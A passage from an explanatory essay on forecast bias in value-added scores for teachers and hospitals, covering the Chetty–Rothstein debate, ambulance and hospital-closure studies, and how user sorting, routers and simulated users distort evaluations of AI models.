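| Cara | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −2 | +1 | −1 |

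The two teachers who score +1 have an average value added of +1, and the two who score −1 have an average of −1. Forecast bias is therefore zero, and a district that replaced low scorers with high scorers would get the improvement it expected. But Ben and Cara are equally good teachers with opposite scores, and more years of data would not correct this.

If there is enough data for noise to disappear, the formula becomes

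> *λ* = (*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *P* + 2*C*)

where *V* is the variance of value added, *P* the variance of persistent bias, and *C* the covariance between the two. In the example, *V* is 2, *P* is 1 and *C* is −1, so *λ* is 1. Forecast bias disappears whenever *C* equals −*P*. Chetty and colleagues call this a knife-edge case and conclude that scores without forecast bias are unlikely to have much persistent bias either. They are right that an exact balance would be a coincidence. An approximate one is easier to believe, because it only requires that good teachers tend to get harder students than the records suggest.

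A district can also remove forecast bias without making the scores fairer. If *λ* is 0.8, multiplying every score by 0.8 brings the forecast bias to zero but leaves the ranking of teachers unchanged. Chetty and colleagues mention this and limit their argument to models that nobody has adjusted after seeing the forecast bias.

### Experiments with randomly assigned classes

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, ran the experiment in Los Angeles. They began with teachers who had applied for a national certificate and matched each with a colleague in the same school and grade. For each pair, the principal drew up two class lists and had to be equally satisfied with either assignment. The district then decided at random whether to swap the lists. The analysis covers 78 pairs of classrooms with 3,194 students and uses four earlier years of non-experimental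 data to predict which class in each pair would do better.

Scores whose baseline included earlier test results predicted the differences between teachers with no significant bias. The best version, which also included the average characteristics of the class, explained just over half of the variation between teachers. Scores based on unadjusted test results exaggerated these differences, though they had some predictive value.

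*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (2013) reports a later and much larger experiment by the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project. The project scored teachers in six districts, including New York, Dallas and Memphis, on data from 2009–10, then randomly assigned class lists to 1,591 of them for the following year. Thomas Kane, who worked on both experiments, writes in *Education Next* that the earlier scores again predicted the results well.

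Some students left the teachers the experiments assigned them. In Los Angeles, 85% were still with their assigned teacher at the end of the year. Kane and Staiger therefore compared students by assigned teacher, since those who moved may have had reasons connected with their results. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the difference it measures. Suppose two assigned teachers' scores differ by 0.20, but enough students move that the average scores of the teachers they actually have differ by only 0.15. If the scores are perfectly accurate, the two groups' results will also differ by 0.15. Dividing this by 0.20 gives a *λ* of 0.75, which looks like a forecast bias of 25%. Researchers can divide by 0.15 instead, but this magnifies any chance error in the results by a third.

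Withdrawals are another risk. Principals withdrew nineteen further pairs in Los Angeles on the day of the swap. This probably did little harm, because the pairs were split almost evenly between those whose lists the district had swapped (ten) and those whose lists it had not (nine). The condition that principals be equally satisfied with either assignment may matter more. A principal who thinks only one teacher can manage a certain group of children won't agree to a swap, so the experiment provides little evidence about the teachers who normally get the most atypical classes.

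*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) also reports that both experiments' estimates of *λ* have standard errors of about 0.2 or more. Even an estimate of exactly 1 would be compatible with a forecast bias of 40%. Rothstein's earlier simulations had put the plausible range at 0 to 40%, so the experiments did not narrow it much.

They also compared teachers only within schools. Education Next describes one experiment between schools (Glazerman and others, 2013), which paid teachers with very high scores to move to randomly chosen schools with many poor students. Results rose in the elementary schools but not in the middle schools.

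### What happens when teachers move

Chetty and colleagues needed much more data than an experiment could supply, so they studied ordinary staff changes in New York City schools, though their paper did not name the district. They had records of about 2.5 million students in grades 3 to 8 between 1989 and 2009, and they matched most of the students to their parents' tax returns.

The first check used tax returns, which show parents' income, marital status, home ownership and retirement savings, and the mother's age. The baseline included none of these, though all of them help predict children's results. Children of richer parents had teachers with slightly higher value-added scores, but the difference vanished among children with the same test score in the previous year. Leaving the parents' characteristics out of the baseline caused a forecast bias of only 0.2%. The bias could have been about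 15% if schools had matched students to teachers entirely on these characteristics.

Parents may still differ in ways that a tax return doesn't show, so Chetty and colleagues turned to teachers who moved. Each year about 30% of the teachers in their data switched grades within a school, 6% switched schools and another 6% left the district. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one of the teachers leaves. The replacement's score is 0.3 higher, so the average score of the fourth-grade teachers rises by 0.1. If the scores are accurate, the next cohort of fourth graders should do 0.1 better than the last. If the departing teacher had a low score only because of difficult classes, somebody else will now teach those children, and the average will rise by less. The regression is

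> change in the grade's average result = constant + *λ* × change in its teachers' average score

This works because the average for the whole grade includes every class, so it doesn't matter which class gets the strong students. Chetty and colleagues also calculated the teachers' scores without data from the two years they were comparing.

The estimate of *λ* was 0.974, which is a forecast bias of 2.6%, and the 95% confidence interval allowed for a bias of up to 9.1%. The standard error was 0.033, about a sixth of the standard errors in the experiments. In the year a teacher in the top 5% joined a grade, the grade's average result rose by 0.042, as the teachers' scores had predicted, while the same students' results in the previous grade rose by only 0.008.

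The method assumes that a cohort of students doesn't get better or worse just as the staff changes. That assumption could fail if a school in an area that is becoming richer attracts both better teachers and better-prepared children. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern in parents' characteristics. In middle schools, where different people teach mathematics and English, a change in the mathematics teachers' scores had no significant effect on English results, although a general improvement in the students should have shown up in both subjects.

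Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger repeated the study in Los Angeles and also found no forecast bias (*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*).

### Rothstein's replication

Rothstein applied the method to 15 years of North Carolina data on grades 3 to 5 and at first got almost the same answer, estimating *λ* at 1.03 (standard error 0.02). Rothstein then replaced the students' results with their results from the previous year, before they had met these teachers. A change of teachers can't affect earlier results, so the slope should have been zero, but it was 0.144 (standard error 0.021). When a grade's teachers got better scores, its new students had also arrived better prepared, so some of the improvement that the method credited to teachers may have been due to the students.

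Allowing for the students' earlier results lowered *λ* to 0.93, or to 0.89 when Rothstein measured their gains over the year. The New York and Los Angeles researchers ran the same check on their own data. The slope was 0.23 in New York, about the same as North Carolina's 0.23 with the comparable method, and slightly larger in Los Angeles, at 0.27.

Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing teachers. A teacher who appears in the data for only one year has no score from other years, and Chetty and colleagues usually left out such teachers and their students. Because schools tend to give stronger students to stronger teachers, dropping a strong teacher's class makes both the grade's teachers and its students look weaker than they were. This brings back the sorting between classes that the grade average was supposed to cancel.

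Adding the missing teachers back with an average score lowers *λ* to between 0.83 and 0.90 in North Carolina, depending on how the analysis adjusts for students' preparation. Chetty and colleagues had reported 0.88 from a similar check for New York. Rothstein's best estimate is about 0.85, or a forecast bias of 15%.

The implications for individual teachers depend on *C*, the covariance between value added and persistent bias. Rothstein concludes that the variance of persistent bias is probably 10–35% of the variance of value added. The upper end of this range uses Horváth's (2015) estimate that value added and persistent bias have a correlation of −0.3 in North Carolina. The correlation would be negative if better teachers tended to get harder students. The table applies the formula for *λ* to the competing estimates of forecast bias.

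| Forecast bias | Variance of persistent bias, as a share of that of value added, if the two are uncorrelated | The same, if their correlation is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (New York estimate) | 3% | 13% |
| 9.1% (its upper bound) | 10% | 23% |
| 15% (Rothstein) | 18% | 32% |

With a correlation of −0.3, even the New York estimate allows substantial persistent bias. If value added has a standard deviation of 0.14, a share of 13% means a typical teacher's score is off by about 0.05, however many years of data there are. Rothstein estimates that persistent bias of the size found in North Carolina would misclassify about 25% of teachers, even under favourable assumptions.

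### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected both criticisms in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a reply with the same main title as Rothstein's comment. Chetty had also been an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit about teachers' job protections in which Rothstein testified for the defence.

Chetty and colleagues argue that the cleanest way to handle the missing teachers is to look only at grades where every teacher has a score. In these grades, New York's forecast bias was 1%, and North Carolina and Los Angeles gave similar results. Rothstein objects that fewer than a third of the grades qualify, which makes the estimates imprecise, and that this check did not use the method's preferred comparison between grades within the same school and year. Chetty and colleagues answer that the standard error rises only from about 2 to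 4 percentage points, still small enough to reject Rothstein's estimates.

Chetty and colleagues also object to giving missing teachers an average score. Good teachers tend to work at the same schools. Suppose a school whose teachers are all about 0.2 above average loses one of them and hires someone without a score. Treating the newcomer as average predicts a fall of 0.2 in that class, but the newcomer is probably better than average too, so the real fall will be smaller. *λ* will then come out below 1 even if every known score is accurate. Rothstein accepts this in principle, but thinks it makes little difference because the correlation between teachers at the same school is at most about 0.2. In Chetty and colleagues' simulations, the resulting error was about as large as the drop in *λ* that Rothstein found.

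Chetty and colleagues attribute the slope of 0.144 to earlier test results being on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a good teacher taught fourth grade last year and moves up to fifth. Some of this year's fifth graders had the same teacher last year and did well because of it, so their high earlier results don't show that better students have arrived. A disturbance that affects a whole school on test day can produce a similar link, because the same year's results enter both the teachers' scores and the students' records. When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same students the year before, the slope in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which is not statistically significant, while *λ* hardly changed. If the link arises in these ways, subtracting the effect of earlier results, as Rothstein does, gives good teachers too little credit.

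Rothstein's rebuttal predicts students' results only from characteristics that earlier teachers could not have changed, such as ethnicity, disability and eligibility for free school lunches. The slope was still 0.035, with a standard error of 0.009. This is good evidence that something other than the mechanical link affected the North Carolina results. But the slope disappeared when Rothstein included the missing teachers, which suggests that the problem was the choice of classes, not the method. Chetty and colleagues add that parents' characteristics showed no such relationship in New York.

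The main remaining source of disagreement about forecast bias is the treatment of missing teachers, and the estimates fall within a fairly narrow range. Chetty and colleagues note that the competing estimates of *λ* are 0.86, 0.93 and 0.96. If a district chose teachers in a way predicted to raise results by 0.10, the true gain would be between 0.086 and 0.096. They argue persuasively that this difference is too small to affect whether such a policy is worthwhile.

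The bias in individual teachers' scores is much less certain. Rothstein calculates that if nothing is known about the correlation between persistent bias and value added, the variance of persistent bias could be anywhere from 4% to 100% of the variance of value added. Chetty and colleagues write that their method does not estimate this kind of bias, that the bias could even exceed Rothstein's estimate, and that future experiments should measure it directly. The exchange offers some reassurance to a district that wants to raise average results, but not to a teacher with an unusual class who is about to lose a job because of a low score.

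### School lotteries

Lotteries for places at oversubscribed schools provide a test that does not depend on which teachers have scores. Rothstein's comment cites Angrist and colleagues, who estimated a *λ* of 0.86 for schools' value-added scores in Boston, with a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.02, so this test alone does not rule out zero forecast bias.

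Angrist and colleagues then tested more strictly whether persistent bias is zero at every school. One school's score could be 0.1 too high and another's 0.1 too low without changing *λ*, but this test counts such errors against the scores if they are larger than chance would produce. The Boston scores failed it. Angrist and colleagues also estimated a correlation of −0.35 between schools' value added and the bias in their scores, though with a large margin of error. If that estimate is correct, the better schools in Boston tend to get too little credit, as Ann did in the example with four teachers.

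Some of the more favourable lottery studies addressed an easier question. Education Next cites research on Boston-area charter schools that found similar effects of a year's attendance whether it compared lottery winners with losers or used ordinary statistical adjustment. This is an average over many schools, which can be right even if the scores of individual schools are wrong. The Charlotte study is stronger evidence because it tested individual schools' scores, but it too reported only that they were unbiased as predictors.

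The Boston result is about schools, not teachers, and families have more say in which school a child attends than in which classroom. In New York, 85% of the variation in teachers' value added was within schools, which Chetty and colleagues think is one reason sorting biased the estimates so little there.

### The importance of last year's score

Chetty and colleagues also tested which parts of the baseline mattered. They removed information from it step by step and used teachers who moved to estimate the forecast bias each time.

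| What the baseline includes | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores and all other characteristics of the student, class and school | 2.6% |
| Only earlier scores, including class and school averages | 3.8% |
| Only the student's own earlier scores in mathematics and English | 4.8% |
| Only the student's own earlier score in the same subject | 10.2% |
| Everything except earlier scores | 45.4% |
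| Only the grade and year | 66% |

Two earlier scores did far better than a long list of other characteristics. Correcting for Rothstein's criticisms would probably raise some of these figures, but a correction of 10 or 15 points would not close a 40-point gap. The Los Angeles experiment supports this conclusion, because all the scores that predicted results without significant bias took earlier test results into account.

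Last year's score works well as a baseline partly because it already reflects a child's family and earlier schooling. Schools also seem to rely heavily on earlier results, and on factors related to them, when they form classes.

Kane makes a more general version of this point in Education Next. He begins with a 1986 study in which the economist Robert LaLonde found that statistical estimates of a job-training programme's effect were very different from the results of a randomised experiment. Kane suggests that the reasons people join a training programme are mostly hidden from researchers, while schools may assign students using much the same records that researchers have. Researchers can't see a child's motivation, which affects results, but if the people who form the classes can't see it either, it will not differ systematically between teachers and so will add noise to their scores but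 no bias.

Kane also warns that few states or districts include the average characteristics of a student's class or school in their baselines, although most of the studies did. The 2.6% therefore applies to a better baseline than the ones used to evaluate many teachers.

Some uses of AI have a good equivalent of last year's score. A tutoring company can test its users before they begin, and a programming tool can run a project's automated tests before and after an edit. Many other uses have no earlier measurement of the same outcome. A customer's billing dispute, for example, has not been resolved before. The company knows the type of request and how the customer's other requests turned out, but these may be no better as a baseline than school records without test scores. If the forecast bias were also 45%, an assistant that scored 10 points above another would have a resolution rate only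 about 5.5 points higher when requests were assigned at random. New York's figure may not hold for customer service, and the company would have to run an A/B test to find its own.

Kane's argument suggests that when software decides which model gets each request, the company can improve the baseline by recording everything the software used to decide and including all of it. Information the software did not have cannot have influenced its choice. This works as long as each model still gets some requests of every kind.

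## The sorting of patients to hospitals and of users to AI models

Hospital mortality scores have no equivalent of last year's test score, because a patient's death has no earlier measurement to adjust for. Many uses of AI also lack an earlier measurement of the outcome, so hospitals may be a better guide to them than schools.

### Unrecorded severity

Medicare takes most of the information for its baselines from hospitals' bills. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, give several reasons to doubt that the bills contain enough information. The recorded characteristics explain little of the variation in patients' survival, gaps in the records may be related to hospital quality, and the diagnoses on a bill depend partly on what the hospital gains by recording them. Medicare also leaves out race and income so that the adjustment does not excuse hospitals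 that treat poor patients badly. But if poverty itself slows recovery, hospitals with many poor patients will get worse scores than they deserve.

Suppose two 78-year-olds with diabetes come in with pneumonia. One walked to the hospital, and the other has been in bed for a week and is confused. Their bills look the same, so the baseline gives both a 12% risk of death, although their true risks in an average hospital are 6% and 18%. If three-quarters of a hospital's patients are like the second one and the rest are like the first, its true expected death rate is 15%, and its score will be 3 points worse than it should be. This bias makes the best hospitals look worse than they are where doctors send them the sickest patients, and better than they are where healthier patients travel further to reach them.

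Comparing two hospitals can mislead even if the records are complete. Doyle and colleagues imagine two hospitals that each readmit 5% of their healthy patients and 30% of their sick ones, while an average hospital readmits 5% and 20%. If 90% of the first hospital's patients are healthy, its readmission rate is 7.5%, which is 1 point above its baseline, the rate an average hospital would have with the same patients. If 90% of the second hospital's patients are sick, its rate is 27.5%, or 9 points above its baseline. The second hospital looks far worse, but any patient would do equally well at either. Two AI models that are equally bad at hard requests will get different scores for the same reason if one receives more of them. A company can avoid this by calculating each model's results for each type of request, then averaging them over the same mix of types.

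### Ambulance companies with different habits

Doyle and colleagues tested hospital scores using similar patients who went to different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. They found such patients in places with more than one ambulance company. Dispatchers there often rotate calls between companies or send the nearest ambulance, and the companies tend to take patients to different hospitals. In New York City, among patients who lived near a public hospital, 64% of those picked up by a fire department ambulance went to that hospital, compared with 29% of those picked up by a private one.

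For each patient, Doyle and colleagues calculated the average score of the hospitals where the same ambulance company took its other patients. They then compared patients from the same postal code whose companies favoured different hospitals:

> effect of one point of hospital score = difference in patients' outcomes / difference in their hospitals' scores

Dividing is necessary because the company only partly determines which hospital a patient goes to. If one company's other patients go to hospitals that score 2 points higher, its patients in a shared postal code go to hospitals that score only about 1.1 points higher.

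The study covered 546,700 Medicare admissions between 2008 and 2012 for 29 conditions, such as strokes and broken hips, that leave people little choice about going to hospital. Patients' age, sex and other illnesses were nearly unrelated to the ambulance company's habits. The distance travelled and the level of care in the ambulance differed somewhat with those habits, so Doyle and colleagues adjusted for them. Their earlier work had found that differences in deaths did not appear on the first day, which makes it less likely that care in the ambulance caused them.

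The table shows the difference in outcomes, in percentage points, between hospitals with high and low values of each measure (two standard deviations apart). Standard errors are in brackets.

| Hospital measure | Patient outcome | Ordinary comparison | Ambulance comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate within 30 days | Death within 30 days | +1.1 (0.2) | +2.1 (0.8) |
| Readmission rate within 30 days | Readmission within 30 days | +1.4 (0.2) | +2.7 (0.7) |
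| Use of recommended treatments | Death within a year | −0.4 (0.2) | −3.8 (1.4) |
| Patients' ratings of their stay | Death within a year | −0.6 (0.2) | −2.8 (1.1) |

All four measures predicted what happened to patients whose hospital depended on the ambulance. The effects were larger than in the ordinary comparison, as expected if better hospitals get sicker patients. For deaths within 30 days, though, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

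The study provides weaker evidence on whether the scores are the right size. Two standard deviations of the death-rate measure are about 2.6 points, so an effect of 2.1 points implies a *λ* of about 0.8. The standard error is 0.3, so the estimate is compatible with no forecast bias and also with a bias of 70%. The match is also loose because Medicare calculates the death rates from three conditions, while the study covers patients with any of 29.

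### What happens when a hospital closes

*Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) measured forecast bias much more precisely by adapting the method Chetty and colleagues used on teachers who moved. When a hospital closes, its patients go elsewhere. Suppose the hospital treated 16% of an area's patients and its adjusted death rate was 5 percentage points above that of nearby hospitals. If the scores are accurate, the area's death rate should fall by 0.8 percentage points. The paper compared such predictions with what happened after 754 closures, using Medicare records of over 30 million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, strokes, pneumonia or broken hips.

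Unadjusted scores overstated hospitals' effects on deaths by 40% and on readmissions by 30%. Risk adjustment reduced both overstatements to about 7% or less. It helped much less for costs and length of stay, where the overstatement fell from about 50% to about 40%.

The result for deaths is surprisingly good for a baseline with no earlier outcome in it. Kane's argument about schools may explain it, since the people who choose a hospital in an emergency probably can't predict death much better than the baseline does. Length of stay may depend more on things that are the same whichever hospital treats the patient, such as whether the patient has someone at home or a nursing home nearby. Whatever the reason, the same records for the same patients gave a good baseline for deaths and a poor one for length of stay, so a company that has validated its baseline for one deployment outcome can't assume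 it works for another.

Chandra and colleagues' scores allowed for drift and for the number of patients, which makes them better than the ones Medicare has published. Patients chose their new hospitals, so the result applies to closures and may not hold for patients sent to hospitals at random. Staiger, one of the three economists, co-founded and partly owns a company that sells performance measurement to health care providers.

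An AI company could run this test whenever it retires a model, because that model's users have to move to others. It would use the models' scores to predict how much these users' success rate will change, then compare the prediction with the actual change. Retirements often coincide with launches and price changes, so the company should compare the change with that among users of other models over the same weeks.

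### Scores for individual hospitals

As with teachers, individual hospitals' scores can be wrong even when forecast bias is close to zero. Evidence comes from Upper Austria, where hospitals take turns admitting patients, so the day someone falls ill largely decides where they go. *Evaluating Hospital Performance* used this rota to estimate hospitals' effects on deaths and readmissions from 2005 to 2018, and found that the estimates differed substantially from those produced by standard risk adjustment. Some difference is inevitable because estimates that rely only on the rota are noisier.

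*Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (Hull, 2018) dealt with that noise as the Boston lottery study had, by combining estimates based on ambulance companies with ordinary risk-adjusted scores. Using the combined estimates barely changed which types of hospital gain when Medicare pays for performance, but it made the gains and losses larger.

Hull also found that in most areas, patients tended to go to hospitals that suited them. Rankings are therefore of limited use to patients, since the hospital with the best average may not be the best for a particular illness. Similar sorting would distort the success rates in AI companies' logs. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of coding requests and 60% of writing requests, model B does the reverse, and half of all requests are for code. If users have learned to use A for coding and B for writing, both models will have a success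 rate of 80% in the logs. But if the company retired B and sent all requests to A, A's success rate would drop to 70%.

### Users who choose their model

Sorting can also happen without users choosing a model. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of a router, software that picks a model for each request. If the router sends harder requests to a larger model, that model may look worse in a plain comparison of the logs.

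Users' reasons for choosing a model are much harder to record than the factors that determine a router's choice. Suppose half of a company's users are easygoing and approve of 80% of answers, while the other half are demanding and approve of 40%. Two models write equally good answers, but easygoing users send three-quarters of their requests to model A and demanding users send three-quarters of theirs to model B. The logged approval rate will be 70% for A and 50% for B. If temperament is not in the records, neither the baseline nor more data will remove this false 20-point gap.

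Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, work out what a company needs to find the true values. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The graph contains the request, the user's unrecorded traits, the model, its output and the outcome. The traits affect both the choice of model and the outcome, which is why the logs are misleading.

The solution depends on two arrows being absent from the diagram. The traits have no arrow to the output, because two people who send the same request to the same model will get the same range of answers. The model has no direct arrow to the outcome, because it affects the outcome only through its output. This second assumption would be false if users rated an answer higher when they saw a famous model's name, so a company using this method would do well to hide the names.

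### A small experiment and replayed outputs

The company has three sources of data. Its logs are large, but the users in them chose their own models. A small experiment assigns models at random and records the outcomes. A simulator replays stored requests through any model to show how that model would have answered, but it can't show what the user would have thought of the answer.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough. Because the experiment assigns models at random, the users who get each model are alike. The output depends only on the request and the model, so the users who see any particular output are alike too. Their average rating of it is therefore the rating that typical users with that request would give. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that people judge the same output in the same way outside the experiment, so the rating still holds if the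 company gives everyone one model. The replays then show how often each model produces each output:

> value of a model on a request = sum over possible outputs of (probability that the model produces the output × average rating of that output in the experiment)

Suppose that for some request, short answers get an average rating of 0.6 in the experiment and long ones get 0.8. If model A writes a short answer in 70% of replays and model B in 20%, A's value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B's is 0.76. Averaging over all requests gives each model's overall value, as long as the requests in the experiment are typical. Real answers differ in far more than length, so in practice a regression predicts the rating from the text of the request and the answer.

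Jin and Syrgkanis write that the method needs both the experiment and the simulator. But a large enough experiment could work without replays, because the company could average each model's outcomes. Replays matter because experiments are small, and a user's rating of one model's answer is also evidence about every other model that writes similar answers.

The logs cannot replace the experiment, since the users who see a given output in the logs are not typical. In the example with easygoing and demanding users, A's answers get 70% approval in the logs and would get 60% from a fair sample of users. But the logs can still show which kinds of answers tend to do better, and the experiment can then correct the level:

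> corrected value = average outcome predicted from the logs + average error of those predictions for that model in the experiment

If the logs predict 70% approval for A and its answers get 60% in the experiment, the average error is −10 points and the corrected value is 60%.

This correction can be noisy. Jin and Syrgkanis tried it on 20 summarising systems. In an experiment with 100 ratings, about five per system, the typical error in a system's value fell only from 0.048 to 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 800 ratings, it fell to 0.031.

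Another way to use the logs is to fit one regression to both sources, minimising

> (1 − *w*) × squared error on the experiment + *w* × squared error on the logs

and to choose the weight *w* that best predicts experimental results left out of the fit. Jin and Syrgkanis call this pooling.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods by their regret, which is how much worse the outcome is than if the method had recommended the best model for every request. In the first benchmark, the 20 systems summarised 48 difficult news articles and an AI model graded the summaries. Pooling did best overall, with regret on average 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the logs alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 experimental ones, regret was 0.0128 for pooling and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental outcomes, the experiment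 alone did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121.

These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method does not use the logs, so the number of logged outcomes should not affect its regret. Yet with 20 experimental outcomes, its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged outcomes and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000, a difference more than half as large as pooling's advantage.

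The second benchmark used AI-written fixes for real software problems. One method used the logs only to learn a compact description of each fix, from features such as its size and how much of the code it touched, and then used the experiment to learn how that description relates to the outcome. It did well when the outcome mostly measured the fix's style. Once the outcome gave more than about a quarter of the full weight to whether the fix worked, methods that used logged outcomes did better. The description explained 35% of the variation in the style-based outcome but only 8% when success had its full weight, because it had lost the information relevant to success.

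In both benchmarks, Jin and Syrgkanis created the logs and the experiments by resampling real outputs. They designed the sorting, so the results don't show how strong sorting is among real users. The sorting may have been mild in the summarising benchmark, where the logs alone did about as well as the experiment alone.

The method applies only to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the user's traits as well as on the model's first answer, so those traits affect everything the model writes afterward. This restores one of the causal links that the method assumes are absent. A company can replay the first request through a different model, but it has no record of how the user would have replied to the new answer.

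### Simulated users who change with the treatment

An AI model playing the user could supply the missing replies. Developers already test new assistants by giving the simulated user of each version the same short description, such as "a 30-year-old man". This looks like a perfect experiment because the same person seems to use both versions.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that it is closer to an observational study. The description leaves out almost everything about the man, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation. If one health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the simulated user may turn into a serious athlete. If another speaks in general terms, he may turn into someone who rarely exercises. Any difference in satisfaction then mixes the quality of the coaches with the difference between the two men. In a real experiment,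 each coach's result would be an average over the same population:

> real experiment: sum over kinds of user of (share of that kind × their average outcome with this coach)
>
> simulated experiment: sum over kinds of user of (share of that kind given this coach × their average outcome with this coach)

To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. These negative control outcomes work like height in the study of New York's teachers. If the answers differ between the two versions, the simulated people differ too. They measure this difference by adding up the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer and halving the total. If 50% of simulated users are Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents with one version, and the Democratic and Republican shares are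 swapped with the other, the result is 0.2.

Chance produces some distance even if nothing has changed. Lin and colleagues usually ran each simulated user 30 times with each version. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, chance then produces an average distance of about 0.10. With the five runs per user they could afford for Gemini 3 Flash, it is about 0.25.

Six AI models acted as simulated users. In one setting, the users answered a political survey question after reading a statement that favoured one of the answers. In the other two, they talked to an assistant instructed to praise or criticise a particular book or film. Most of the models drifted substantially. GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma 3 model drifted very little in the film setting, perhaps because weaker models infer less about the person they are playing. If so, better models could drift more.

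Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the drift by adding detail to the simulated user's description. After a conversation, they asked the user about further traits, picked one set of answers at random from the two versions of the user, and gave it to both versions at the start of the next round. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models in the survey. Questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome generally reduced it. The estimated treatment effect changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates. The procedure did not always work, and GPT-OSS-20B's drift hardly changed.

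A steady estimate doesn't prove that the drift has gone. For some models in the book setting, demographic answers barely differed between versions, even though the estimated effect was still changing from round to round. Race and citizenship are weak predictors of whether someone likes a certain kind of novel, so demographic answers may not reveal the drift that matters. Even if the simulated people are the same for both versions, they may not behave like real people.

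### Comparing users of the same version

Sometimes a company runs no experiment and gives a new version to everyone on the same day, just as the advertising starts and the press reports on the launch. Usage rises, and nobody can tell how much of the increase the model caused. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a paper from Google, Tribbia (2026) proposes using the fact that versions are better at some tasks than at others. Two people may use the same version in the same week but experience different quality because one mostly writes code and the other fiction.

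The method first records how each user divides their time among tasks, and then freezes these shares. Each user's exposure to quality is

> exposure = sum over tasks of (user's past share of the task × current version's rated quality on the task)

Subtracting the average exposure of everyone on the same version removes whatever affects them all equally, such as the advertising. A regression then tests whether users with higher exposure are more active, adjusting for subscription type and past activity. The shares are frozen because people do more of what a new version does well, which makes current shares partly a result of quality. Using current shares would be like including a customer's tone in the fifth message in the baseline.

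Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions, where quality had a known effect on how many days a week users were active. The method recovered 81–88% of that effect. It recovered 63% without the adjustment for versions and 62% when it used current shares.

Most of the shortfall comes from noise in the shares. Estimating them from three weeks of data instead of seven lowered the recovery from 87% to 78%. Tribbia corrects for the noise by dividing the estimate by the reliability of the shares, 0.861, which turns 0.876 into 1.017, close to the true value of 1. But the same correction made the estimates less accurate for the other two outcomes in the simulation. It moved the estimated effect on session length from 0.396, which was almost exactly right, to 0.459, and the estimated effect on the risk of leaving from −0.82 to −0.95, further from the true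 value of −0.6. A company with real data doesn't know the true values, so it would have trouble telling whether the correction had helped.

The simulation does not test the method's most important assumption, which is that coders and fiction writers with the same subscription and past activity would be equally active apart from the effect of quality. The simulation's design determines whether this is true, but it could easily fail in real data. If employers start telling their programmers to use AI in the same months that coding quality improves, coders will become more active, and the method will wrongly attribute that increase to the better model.

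The simulation's numbers make this worry more serious. Rated quality rises from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing starts with an exposure 0.43 higher than someone with the opposite split, and ends with one 0.38 higher. The gap hardly changes, so the method mostly compares coders with writers and uses little information from the improvements themselves.

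One of Tribbia's own checks supports the same conclusion. The next version's quality can't affect what users do today, just as fifth-grade teachers can't affect fourth-grade results, but the check estimated a strong effect. Tribbia explains that exposure to the next version had a correlation of 0.97 with exposure to the current one, because every task improved in the simulation. Real versions that get better at some tasks and worse at others would make the test more informative and give the method more variation to use.

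Tribbia argues for doing without an experiment because companies find it costly to keep some users on an old version for months. But a company could delay the new version for a random 2% of users for two weeks. This would measure at least the new version's early effect without assuming anything about coders and writers.

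## Whether the measured outcome stands for quality

An A/B test can show accurately how much a new version of an AI model raises users' ratings, but not whether higher ratings mean better answers. Every adjusted outcome has this limitation. Suppose one tutor raises exam marks by 8 points, mostly with material that students forget by the summer, and another raises them by 5 points with material they remember. A school that assigns students to the two tutors at random will correctly find that the first has the larger effect on marks. But if the school wants students to still know the subject a year later, choosing by marks will lead it to the wrong tutor. A larger experiment would make the school more confident in that choice without correcting it.

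How much this matters depends on how closely the measured outcome tracks the one people care about. The best evidence comes from schools, where researchers have followed students into adulthood.

### Test scores and adult lives

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) asked in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* whether teachers who raise test scores also improve their students' later lives. They linked the school records of about a million New York students to tax records up to 2011, which showed whether the students had gone to college, how much they earned and whether they had become parents as teenagers.

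In their main method, they compared classrooms by adjusting each student's later outcome for earlier test scores and other characteristics, then checking whether students of teachers with higher value-added scores did better than expected. Having a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation above average for one year between grades 4 and 8 raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. It also lowered the share of girls who became teenage mothers by 0.61 percentage points.

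Students of better teachers earned less in their very early twenties, because more of them were in college, and then overtook the others. At 28, the oldest age with enough data, they earned about 1.3% more. If that advantage stays at 1.3% for a whole career, it adds about $39,000 to a student's lifetime income. Discounted at 5% a year to age 12, when the student is in the teacher's class, that gain is worth about $7,000.

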